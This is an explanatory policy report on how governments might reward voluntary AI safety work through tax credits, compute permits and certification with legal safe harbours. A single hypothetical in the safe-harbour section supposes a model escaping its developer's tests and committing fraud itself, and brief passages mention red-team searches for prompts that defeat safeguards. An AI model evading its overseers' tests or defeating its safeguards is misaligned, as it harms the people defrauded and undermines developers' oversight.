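# Certifying and crediting voluntary AI safety work

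## The problem of rewarding safety work that no law requires

AI safety work means the money, staff time, computing power and working practices that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its AI systems. The law requires frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability, to do some of this work. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set transparency rules for these companies, on matters such as safety frameworks and the reporting of serious incidents. Much of the rest is voluntary. Developers choose, for example, how many engineers to put on security, which outside tests to buy and whether to hold a model back. Late in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees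 to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

Several scholars and commentators want to reward safety work that no law requires with a credit, meaning any benefit tied to verified safety work, such as a tax reduction, protection from some lawsuits, a cheaper permit, or preference when a government buys software. A credit makes sense only if developers would otherwise do too little safety work, and if someone can distinguish the extra work from what they would have done anyway. No known scheme does this in full for AI, so much of the evidence comes from tax credits, carbon offsets and certification in other industries, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

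### Why a developer may do too little

Suppose a developer can pay an outside firm $2 million to test whether criminals could steal or misuse its new model. (These figures are invented.) On average, the test would prevent $10 million of harm. The developer would have borne $1.5 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would have borne the remaining $8.5 million. The test would prevent far more harm than it costs, but a developer that considers only its own finances will decline it, because it would spend $2 million to save $1.5 million.

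*Racing to Safety*, by the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, argues that AI laboratories collect the rewards of powerful systems while the public carries the gravest risks. It claims that the laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. That ratio alone cannot prove that they invest too little in safety, because nobody has established what the right ratio would be and the figure depends heavily on which projects count as safety.

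Competition also discourages voluntary safety work. A safety method can cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a company that publishes one pays the full cost of developing something its rivals then use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI, lists these spillovers among the industry's main distortions, along with a race for market share and the damage that one company's disaster would do to every company's reputation. Time spent on safety can also slow a company down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors model firms that must divide their resources between speed and safety.

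Amodei (2026), however, defends copying in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety methods and feel pressure to match responsible practices. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, visible safety work helps companies recruit, and the shortfall is smaller than the basic argument implies. But this is one executive's account of his own company, and he grants that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real".

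A developer could still recover its costs by charging more for a safer product if buyers could recognise one, but they mostly cannot. Two chatbots may look alike to a bank's purchasing department even though only one went through months of testing for misuse, and the bank will not pay extra for a difference it cannot see. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe large corporate customers as uncertain how to measure, reduce or govern the risks of the AI they adopt. They recommend independent audits partly because audits narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know.

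The strength of the argument depends on the kind of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers. In this model, a firm's profit rises when its own costs fall and drops when its rivals' costs fall, and competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, however, because its training benefits every firm and the fees return only part of the gain. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and not catastrophes.

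The insurance study also supports this, finding far less evidence of distorted incentives for ordinary product accidents than for catastrophic accidents of other kinds. It concludes that other distortions matter at least as much as bankruptcy, which distorts incentives because a company cannot pay damages beyond its assets. On 2025 finances, a $20 billion liability would not have ruined Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though it might well have ruined several start-ups. The case for a reward is therefore strongest for rare, severe harms to outsiders, but a fall in the risk of those harms is also the hardest to observe.

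The shortfall is in the use of existing safety methods as well as in research. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. A credit that paid only for new research would not provide those incentives.

### Pledges, and how companies revise them

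Voluntary pledges have been the usual answer so far. In 2023 leading developers signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, eight promises that included testing by outside experts, and said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Researchers later scored how well they did, and the White House accord of September 2026 added another voluntary text. Companies also wrote their own frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve and describes their effectiveness as uncertain, partly because no standardised external audits exist. Anthropic published one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in that version to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached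 the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, chiefly when it has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures.

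Anthropic's main reason for the change was a version of the competitive argument, that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons: its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. The decision was the company's own. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance. The version history kept by Anthropic (2026) lists three smaller revisions by the end of May, one of which made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

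The episode is a reason to base credits on completed work. A credit for the 2023 promise would have rewarded something Anthropic later withdrew. A credit could instead have rewarded work the company had actually done, such as the filters against chemical and biological weapons requests that it introduced under its stricter safety standard in May 2025. The promise did have some effect while it lasted, since Anthropic says the policy led it to build those filters. Even under the looser wording, the company delayed a model later in 2026.

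### Four steps from work to reward

Any scheme has to define the work, measure it, verify the claim and attach a credit. Crediting the $2 million security test can go wrong at each of these steps.

If the rule covers "security testing of AI systems", a test might include both looking for ways to make the model help with a cyberattack and checking the developer's billing website. Both fit the definition, but only the first has much to do with harm from AI. A narrower definition would exclude the website check, but it might also exclude a new kind of test that nobody had thought of when officials drafted the rule. The underlying question is what the rule is meant to achieve. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of specialists, criticises early AI standards for describing how an organisation should make decisions without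 settling whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. The group wants governments to set those goals first.

The next problem is how to measure the work. Spending is the easiest measure, but it does not show how good the work is, since $2 million can pay for a thorough test or merely a slow one. The developer can also add $500,000 of routine software maintenance to the same bill. This is relabelling, or reporting ordinary spending under a heading that earns a reward.

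Verification can fail even if nobody lies. The developer chooses the testing firm, pays it and may hire it again. If the developer provides an earlier version of the model, the report will describe a system that no customer uses, and if it allows two weeks for tests that need two months, the testing will be incomplete. An official who reads only the summary has no way to notice either problem.

The credit may also be the wrong size. If a test costs $2 million and spares the developer $1.5 million of harm, the developer loses $500,000 by running it. A 20 per cent credit, worth $400,000, is too small to change its decision, but a 30 per cent credit, worth $600,000, is enough. Another developer, whose banking customers already insist on the test, collects the credit at either rate without doing anything differently.

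### Measures, audits and certificates

Input measures record what a developer put in, such as money, staff or computing power. Process measures record what it did, such as the tests it ran or the flaws it repaired. Outcome measures record how far risk fell, which is what the public wants. The employees whom Anthropic reassigned in late 2026 are an input. The company also reported that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, which is an ambiguous process measure. Amodei described the scale as representative of what AI-driven searches were uncovering across the industry, so the count may reflect better search tools as much as greater effort. An outsider cannot tell from either figure how much harder it has become to steal a model.

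One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) comes closer to measuring an outcome. The company aimed to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. The goal at least compares performance with a benchmark, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and finding more ways around the filters does not necessarily mean that fewer remain.

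An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Certification, which often follows an audit, is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is the approval of an auditing or certifying body by an authority such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. In the invented example, the security test would be the audit if the testers worked to stated criteria, and a published statement that the model meets a named security standard would be the certificate. People would have little reason to trust the testing firm's statements unless the firm was accredited.

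Some certificates cover an organisation's management system, for instance whether it assigns responsibility for risk and reviews its decisions, while others cover a particular product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group warns that people often mistake the first kind for the second. A developer could hold a management certificate while selling a model that no outsider has examined. The group thinks AI assessments will often need to cover both the management system and the product.

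A certificate of compliance records that a developer met a standard, not how much it improved. A developer that barely met the standard receives the same certificate as one that completely rebuilt its security, or one that met the standard years ago and has done nothing since. A credit for going further rewards improvement, so whoever awards it has to know where the developer started. Governments can attach a legal or commercial advantage to the certificate, but they then reward developers for meeting the standard, regardless of how much they improved.

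Safety work is additional if it would not have happened without the reward. Judging additionality requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what the developer would have done without the reward. Suppose a developer would have bought a $1.2 million security test, but a 20 per cent credit persuades it to buy a larger one for $2 million. The government has paid $400,000 for $800,000 of extra testing. If the developer would have spent $1.8 million anyway, the same $400,000 bought only $200,000 of extra testing, and if it would have spent the full $2 million, the credit bought none. The invoice, audit and certificate would be the same in all three cases. Nobody can observe the baseline, and the developer, which knows most about it, gains by understating it. Carbon markets and tax authorities have devised tests for this problem, with mixed success.

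### Three positions and the questions between them

One position is to pay developers for safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, and AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes a wider set of rewards that includes government purchasing. A second is to have outside bodies certify developers and to attach legal or commercial advantages to the certificate. This is close to the "regulatory markets" of Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete to supply oversight, and to the audits and purchasing standards that Tomei and colleagues favour. A third is not to rely on voluntary certificates at all. This is close to the view of critics who, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treat laboratories' safety commitments as worthless after Anthropic rewrote its policy.

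People can hold parts of more than one position. Amodei takes voluntary steps while also asking for legislation that would make testing compulsory. Some supporters of certification also want a government to designate the private assessors, which are then called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Much of the disagreement is about five questions. Can anyone count developers' safety spending and activities without encouraging them to relabel ordinary work? Can anyone measure whether a system became safer, rather than how hard its developer tried? How can a scheme separate extra work from work that would have happened anyway? Who should check developers' claims, and how much of a company's models and records should the checkers see? And when other industries adopted voluntary certificates, did firms change their behaviour, or did the certificates go mainly to firms that were already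 better (a selection effect)?

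## The case for paying developers through tax credits and cheaper permits

People who want governments to pay for safety work start with what is politically feasible in the United States. Yonathan Arbel, writing in AI Frontiers in April 2026, argues that there is little support in Washington for mandates, whereas senators can back a tax credit without voting to restrict American companies. He also thinks legislators would struggle to write a good mandate because researchers still don't know enough about how to make models safe. Paying for research now could produce methods that a later law would require, or that a court would treat as reasonable care in a negligence case. A government can also adjust a credit, raising it if AI keeps advancing quickly and cutting it if progress stalls.

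### A credit on research spending

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to put a tax incentive for AI safety into that year's budget package, as Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Its proposal, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, would give developers a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what they invest in qualifying research. It lists eight research areas: security, alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), robustness and fail-safes, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI.

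To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where needed for security, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses risks and responds to incidents. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would run the scheme. The credit would expire after ten years, which would force Congress to review whether it had worked.

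The short proposal leaves unclear whether a developer earns the credit on all its qualifying spending or only on the increase over the previous year. Haykel settles this with an example in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation. An imaginary developer called Matrix spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a 25 per cent credit on the whole amount, or $10 million. A developer must therefore spend more than it did the year before to qualify, but it then earns credit on every dollar. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would receive $10 million after adding $1 million of research, whereas a credit on the increase alone would pay it $250,000.

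The existing federal research credit is closer to the cheaper version. It pays up to 20 per cent of research spending above a base amount, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. Haykel argues that the entry condition makes the new credit reward new investment rather than existing work, but in the Matrix example most of the money could go to existing work. (A previous-year baseline also weakens the incentive to expand, since every increase raises the next year's bar.)

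The value of the $10 million is also uncertain, because Haykel calls it the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A credit normally comes straight off the tax a company owes, as Compute Law Blog explains, so Matrix would save $10 million. But exempting $10 million of income from the 21 per cent corporate tax, a rate given in LPE Project's *Big Pharma's Get Out of U.S. Tax Free Card*, would save it only $2.1 million, or about five cents for each dollar of research. The larger figure is the more natural reading, because the group consistently calls its proposal a 25 per cent credit. Loss-making developers owe no income tax, so they would gain nothing under either reading. Haykel therefore suggests the government could pay them in cash or let them transfer the credit to another company.

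The credit would reimburse a quarter of the cost of developing a safety method, and the duty to publish the method in return addresses the copying problem. Publication would also give outsiders something to examine. The eight research areas are harder to defend. A developer could earn the full credit for privacy work that its business customers already expect, though such work does little about rare, severe harms. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers must match AI tax measures to specific harms, and the eight areas cover very different harms.

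### Orphan drugs and the next dollar

The two largest US federal tax breaks for research saved companies more than $100 billion in 2021, according to *Bad breaks*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. These breaks make work on more powerful AI models cheaper as well as work on safer ones, so they give companies no new reason to choose safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel therefore propose a separate credit for AI safety research. They argue that it could make safety research profitable without making work on more powerful models unprofitable.

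Their precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because so few patients would buy the treatments. The Act offers them tax credits for clinical trials of drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Regulators have approved more than 650 such drugs since it passed, according to BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress*. Arbel stresses that these companies already had plenty of money, and says the credit changed where they spent the "next marginal dollar".

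In an invented example, a research director has $10 million left for one more project. A capability project would bring the company $12 million, and a safety project would bring it $11 million through fewer accidents and easier sales. The director chooses the capability project because it gains $2 million rather than $1 million. With a 25 per cent credit, the safety project costs $7.5 million and gains $3.5 million, so the director switches. The credit is tiny compared with the company's total spending on capability, but it only has to exceed the $1 million difference between the two projects' gains.

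Arbel expects many such switches because safety work starts from such a low level. His example is OpenAI, which publicly promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but later, he writes, left the team with 1 to 2 per cent.

The orphan-drug record only partly supports the case for tax credits. The Act combines a 25 per cent research credit with seven years of protection from generic competition for a new drug (Orr 2023, *Congress Must Fix the Inflation Reduction Act*), so the approvals do not show what the credit would have achieved alone. A developer that publishes a safety method gets no such protection. Arbel would fill part of this gap with patents that let inventors charge modest royalties but require them to license their methods to everyone.

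A drug trial also has a clear end, when the regulator approves or refuses the drug. Narotzki, a University of Akron scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, notes that AI safety research has no comparable endpoint. The draft proposes starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research, tests against malicious attacks and staff training in secure design, and refining them as the field matures. It argues that waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability work.

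### Paying buyers and taking money back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also give tax credits to customers. In Arbel's example, a business chooses between two AI providers, only one of which has a safety certificate. Buying from the certified provider might earn the business a tax credit of 10 per cent of the price of each token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. A business that spent $1 million a year on the service would save $100,000, and the uncertified provider would have to cut its price by a tenth to match. The certificate would cover qualities that market prices do not fully reflect, such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse.

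This credit could also influence foreign developers, because it would depend on the product rather than on where its maker pays tax. Arbel points to American tax advantages for energy-efficient goods, which he says led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products. That precedent is good evidence that a credit can influence foreign companies, but much weaker evidence that the certificate would work, because there is no test of how well a model resists misuse that is as settled as measuring a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel accepts that the criteria would be incomplete at first and suggests updating them once or twice a year.

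The third part of the plan is recapture, in which the government takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety initiatives. The abstract of the 2025 draft, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), also listed escalating tax penalties, which the published article's abstract omits. Under recapture, a developer that had claimed $10 million a year for three years could lose $30 million after a serious failure. The credit would then depend on results as well as spending. But $30 million would be trivial compared with the damage from a catastrophe, and the threat of losing it might encourage a developer to hide smaller failures.

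The tax authority would also need to know that claimed safety research was genuine. Arbel writes that the published article includes mechanisms for attestation (formal statements by claimants) and audit (outside checks on those statements) to deal with capability work presented as safety research. According to a summary on his website of the draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), developers would have to keep detailed safety documentation, and the IRS would draw on its experience of judging ordinary research claims and on emerging industry benchmarks. Narotzki reports that the authors acknowledge tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and may need extensive retraining or help from outside specialists.

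### Permits that cost less for safer developers

A permit scheme can reward a developer without examining what it spent. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes permits for the computing power that developers use to train their most consequential models. A regulator would set a cap on the total, and developers would buy permits and trade them. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier, which would be lower for developers with stronger safeguards. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

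permits needed = computing power used × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ calculations and costs $1 million, and two developers each plan a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take 50 permits before the multiplier is applied. (These figures are invented.) The first developer has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 40 permits and pays $40 million. The second has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.4, so it needs 70 permits and pays $70 million. If the second developer spends $12 million on better security, which lowers its multiplier to 1.0, it needs only 50 permits and saves $20 million on them, a net saving of $8 million.

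A developer that spent the $12 million badly would save nothing, and it could not reduce its multiplier by adding routine maintenance to the bill. This is an advantage over a tax credit, but it depends on the evaluators being right. In this example, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier is worth $5 million to the developer.

The reward also depends on the permit price. At $500,000 a permit, the better security would save the second developer only $10 million, less than the security costs. Christoph says the European Union issued too many permits when it opened its carbon market in 2005, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and he reports that emissions covered by the market have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. That figure includes reductions that the permits did not cause.

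Computing power suits a permit system because outsiders can verify it and regulators can measure it before a model exists, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. Christoph agrees that computing power is not itself harm and uses his multiplier to correct for the difference. He prefers to regulate computing power because judging a model's capabilities is subjective, but evaluators would need much the same judgement to choose between a multiplier of 0.8 and one of 1.4.

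The multiplier also affects how much training the cap allows. With 100 permits, developers can use 100 units of computing power at a multiplier of 1.0 and 125 units at a multiplier of 0.8. Safer developers could therefore train more, which may not always be desirable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023), a theoretical paper, finds that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. A permit discount resembles such a subsidy, so it could be harmful where developers' safeguards are nearly equal.

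Permits would also need a law that binds every large developer, so Christoph gives up the political advantage that Arbel claims for tax credits. He would enforce the law through random audits and escalating penalties, and he warns that developers might split their training into smaller runs to stay below the threshold. The risk multiplier connects his scheme to safety, but a trading system can have other aims. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), for example, propose one in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that rewards efficiency, to help smaller companies and academics and reduce environmental damage.

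### Who should receive the subsidy

A subsidy to one company may replace safety work that another company would have paid for. Tsoy shows how this could happen in a 2026 model of one AI provider and several competing firms that use its system. Each additional unit of safety training reduces the cost of accidents by less than the last. Each firm decides how much safety training is worth having in total and pays for whatever the provider has not supplied.

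If a firm wants 100 units of safety training and the provider has supplied the equivalent of 60, the firm adds 40. If a government subsidy leads the provider to supply 80, the firm adds only 20 and the total remains 100. The subsidy has moved 20 units of work from the firm to the provider without making the system safer. The total will rise only if the subsidy is large enough to get the provider to supply more than 100.

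Subsidising the firms raises total training because it makes a higher target worthwhile. In Tsoy's formula, the target is proportional to (1/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is what a unit of training costs the firm and β describes how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the avoidable accident costs, and a 25 per cent subsidy raises the target by about 15 per cent. The provider may do less in response, but the firms more than make up the difference. When the provider already does so much that the firms add nothing, a subsidy to the provider, rather than to the firms, raises the total.

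Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan would pay the developers of frontier models. If those developers' business customers also pay for safety training, part of the credit could replace the customers' spending. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposed buyer credit would not solve this problem, since customers would earn it for choosing a certified product rather than for making the product safer themselves.

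Tsoy also compares subsidies with other ways of raising safety. A minimum standard for the firms' finished systems increases safety training if it is stricter than the level they would have chosen. An audit that holds the provider to a minimum, like a subsidy to the provider, may lead the firms to cut back on their own safety training. Larger fines for accidents make more training worthwhile. Audits and fines need no subsidy budget, but they reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI. Very strict rules could also drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety training and profits, but the public pays for them. Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the same companies, which as a group would sometimes profit from more training by the provider.

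The results depend on generous assumptions. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so no company can claim a subsidy for work it did not do. He also assumes that additional safety training never makes an AI system less useful and that all firms are alike. Since the model also leaves out catastrophes, it is more useful for showing the need to check who will cut back when someone else receives money than for deciding the size of a credit.

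### Small rewards and rich companies

A credit may be too small to matter to a company that expects enormous gains from a more powerful model. If the research director's capability project would bring in $30 million rather than $12 million, the company would gain $20 million from it, compared with $3.5 million from the subsidised safety project. The company would keep its plans and collect the credit on safety work it was already doing. Less generous designs would provide an even weaker incentive. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an additional 50 per cent of a safety researcher's salary from their taxable income. At a 21 per cent tax rate, that is worth 10.5 cents for each dollar of salary.

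Arbel answers that a credit only has to influence the next decision, and that competition for reputation and talented staff can then extend the change. He would also encourage this competition through public awards. His argument is plausible where safety and capability projects compete for money. It is less convincing where they compete for scarce chips or a few skilled researchers, because the company's main loss is then the capability work it gives up, which a credit based on spending does not cover.

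Arbel argues that companies would have little reason to design elaborate schemes to divert "modest safety subsidies" to capability research, since they already have every incentive to invest in capability and cheating could damage their reputations. But subsidies that modest may also be too small to change a company's research plans. Cheating also doesn't require an elaborate scheme. Relabelling capability work as safety work takes much less effort than doing new research, and it is difficult to tell the two kinds of spending apart.

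Giving public money to some of the world's richest companies is also hard to justify to taxpayers. Arbel again points to the orphan-drug credit, which also went to wealthy companies. The economists' model of the AI race described by the Harris School of Public Policy offers some support for funding them. In that model, giving companies more resources can improve safety when few are racing, because they can do more safety work alongside their capability work. When more companies enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. This counts against one of Haykel's suggestions, paying the credit in cash to developers that make losses, because it could keep more companies in the race.

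Large developers can already claim tax relief for research that has nothing to do with safety, and OpenAI wants the rules changed. Leahey supports the request in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. Refusing a safety credit would leave that general relief in place. Still, the drug industry shows how much such tax breaks can reduce the profits on which companies are taxed. After deductions for research and other costs, pharmaceutical companies' profits on American income were close to zero in 2022, according to LPE Project, while retail sales of prescription drugs in the United States reached $400 billion.

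The complaint about rich companies is strongest against a credit on all qualifying spending. In the Matrix example, a credit on only the increase in spending would still pay 25 cents for each additional dollar of research, but it would cost the government one-fortieth as much.

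## The case for certificates that bring legal and commercial advantages

An outside body issuing a certificate only has to decide whether a developer met a standard, whereas officials paying a tax credit have to work out how much the developer spent on safety and whether the spending was genuine. Supporters of certification want courts, customers and insurers to treat certified developers better, so that developers have a reason to seek the certificate. This costs the treasury very little, although someone else may pay, since a victim loses a claim when a developer is protected from a lawsuit.

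### Regulators that compete for customers

The current proposals grew out of a mandatory plan. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, identify two weaknesses in existing AI governance. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that legislators and officials struggle to turn broad legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Governments have therefore left much of the detail to industry standards bodies, which creates the second weakness, a democratic deficit. These bodies make a political choice when they decide how much risk to accept in return for a more useful system, but voters cannot hold them to account for it.

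Under their proposal, governments would choose the goals and private regulators would find ways of achieving them. A government might decide, for example, how many fraudulent transactions it will tolerate from banks that use AI. It would then license several private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits, and require every bank to hire one. One regulator might write rules and send inspectors, while another might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Because banks could switch regulators, the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency.

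Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better testing methods, which they think governments are unlikely to develop themselves. They describe a Chinese standard that instead specifies the test in detail. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. In a regulatory market, a government could set a similar target while private regulators looked for more thorough tests, such as automated searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

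A company choosing its own regulator may prefer a lenient one, and the main protection against this is the regulator's licence. An early version of the plan, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), required private regulators to show that their methods achieved the government's goals to get or keep a licence. This should work reasonably well for bank fraud, which happens often enough to expose a bad regulator. It is much less reliable for rare catastrophes, because a regulator could do poor work for years before a catastrophe exposed it.

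### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) keeps the competing private regulators but lets developers decide whether to join. He wrote it while he was a fellow at several organisations, including Fathom, a nonprofit that later sponsored California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Under the scheme, a legislature creates a commission to license private governance bodies. Its members might include the federal director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), academics and other outsiders. The commission would check that each applicant was technically competent and independent of the AI industry, but would not have broad powers to make rules. Ball wants to keep its role narrow so that politicians cannot use it for unrelated purposes.

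Each licensed body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer applies for a certificate from the body of its choice, which then audits the developer once a year. Ball prefers to regulate whole companies rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly. Company-level oversight could cover research practices and models used only internally.

In return, the developer receives a safe harbour, which protects it from tort claims (lawsuits in which an injured person seeks compensation for a wrong such as negligence) when a customer's misuse of a model caused the harm. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to rob pensioners, the pensioners could sue the fraudster but not the developer. They could still sue the developer if the model had escaped from the developer's own tests and committed the fraud itself. The safe harbour does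 not cover claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and a developer loses it by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. Every developer under that body then loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since one careless developer could expose all the others to lawsuits.

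The threat of revoking a licence works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. Revoking one licence could expose several of the largest AI companies at once, and Ball himself calls the penalty a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. Ball also wants specialised bodies for areas such as robotics, but Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a body with few members would create little pressure among them.

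The strongest argument for a voluntary scheme is that it can start without settling what every developer must do. The commission could license private bodies that use different standards. These bodies could operate across state lines, so a developer might not need a separate audit in each state. If the requirements became pointless or too expensive, developers could leave and accept ordinary liability. Ball regards this choice as a market test of the whole scheme. It would show whether developers preferred certification to existing law, but not whether certification had reduced harm.

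### Why trade away the right to sue?

Ball argues that courts are a poor place to develop safety standards for frontier AI. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and so give other developers little guidance. When a case goes to trial, judges and jurors with no particular knowledge of AI may have to decide what reasonable care required. Lawyers also have an incentive to sue the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He argues that if a business had caused harm with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm.

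He compares AI developers with telephone companies, which do not have to compensate the victims of telephone fraud. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer can train its model to refuse a fraudster's request, which a telephone company cannot do with its network. The more control a developer has over misuse, the stronger the case for making it pay when it is careless.

Ball also says that only about half of the money from American tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a better way of compensating people, but Ball's plan has no fund like the one that pays victims under the vaccine programme. People harmed by a customer of a certified developer would have to recover what they could from the customer.

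A full safe harbour also removes one reason to be careful. Once certified, the developer is no longer liable for most misuse, so it relies on the private body's standards to decide how much safety work to do. Safety improves if those standards require more than the fear of lawsuits would have produced, but the scheme could make the developer less careful than before if they require less.

Ball suggests weaker forms of protection that would reduce this problem. The safe harbour could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $50 million from a hospital. Under the full safe harbour, the hospital can recover nothing from a certified developer unless it proves something like gross negligence. Under the presumption,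 it only has to prove ordinary carelessness. A negligence case normally requires that anyway, so the presumption may give the developer fairly little extra protection.

The value of the protection determines who joins. In another invented example, a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $30 million a year, while meeting the standards and paying for audits would cost $20 million. It would join for a full safe harbour, but not for a presumption that saves it only $10 million. A developer that already meets most of the standards might need to spend only $3 million more and would join under either arrangement, so the weaker protection would mainly reward a company that had little left to change.

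The calculation also depends on how courts treat misuse. If judges rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, even a full safe harbour will save them little. Opt-in certification therefore needs a credible threat of lawsuits to attract developers. Ball thinks some form of tort liability almost certainly applies already, but nobody yet knows how far it extends.

### What California enacted

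California's Senate Bill 813 was much closer to Ball's plan at first than it was in the end. Under a 2025 draft, the state's Attorney General would have designated private regulators for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models. By January 2026 the bill provided for a state commission, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed Fathom as the bill's source. A later draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have had the commission write a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard.

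The enacted version contains no commission, presumption or pair of standards. The state Senate approved it by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The vote supports the claim that voluntary schemes are politically easier than mandates, but the bill was much weaker than what Ball had proposed.

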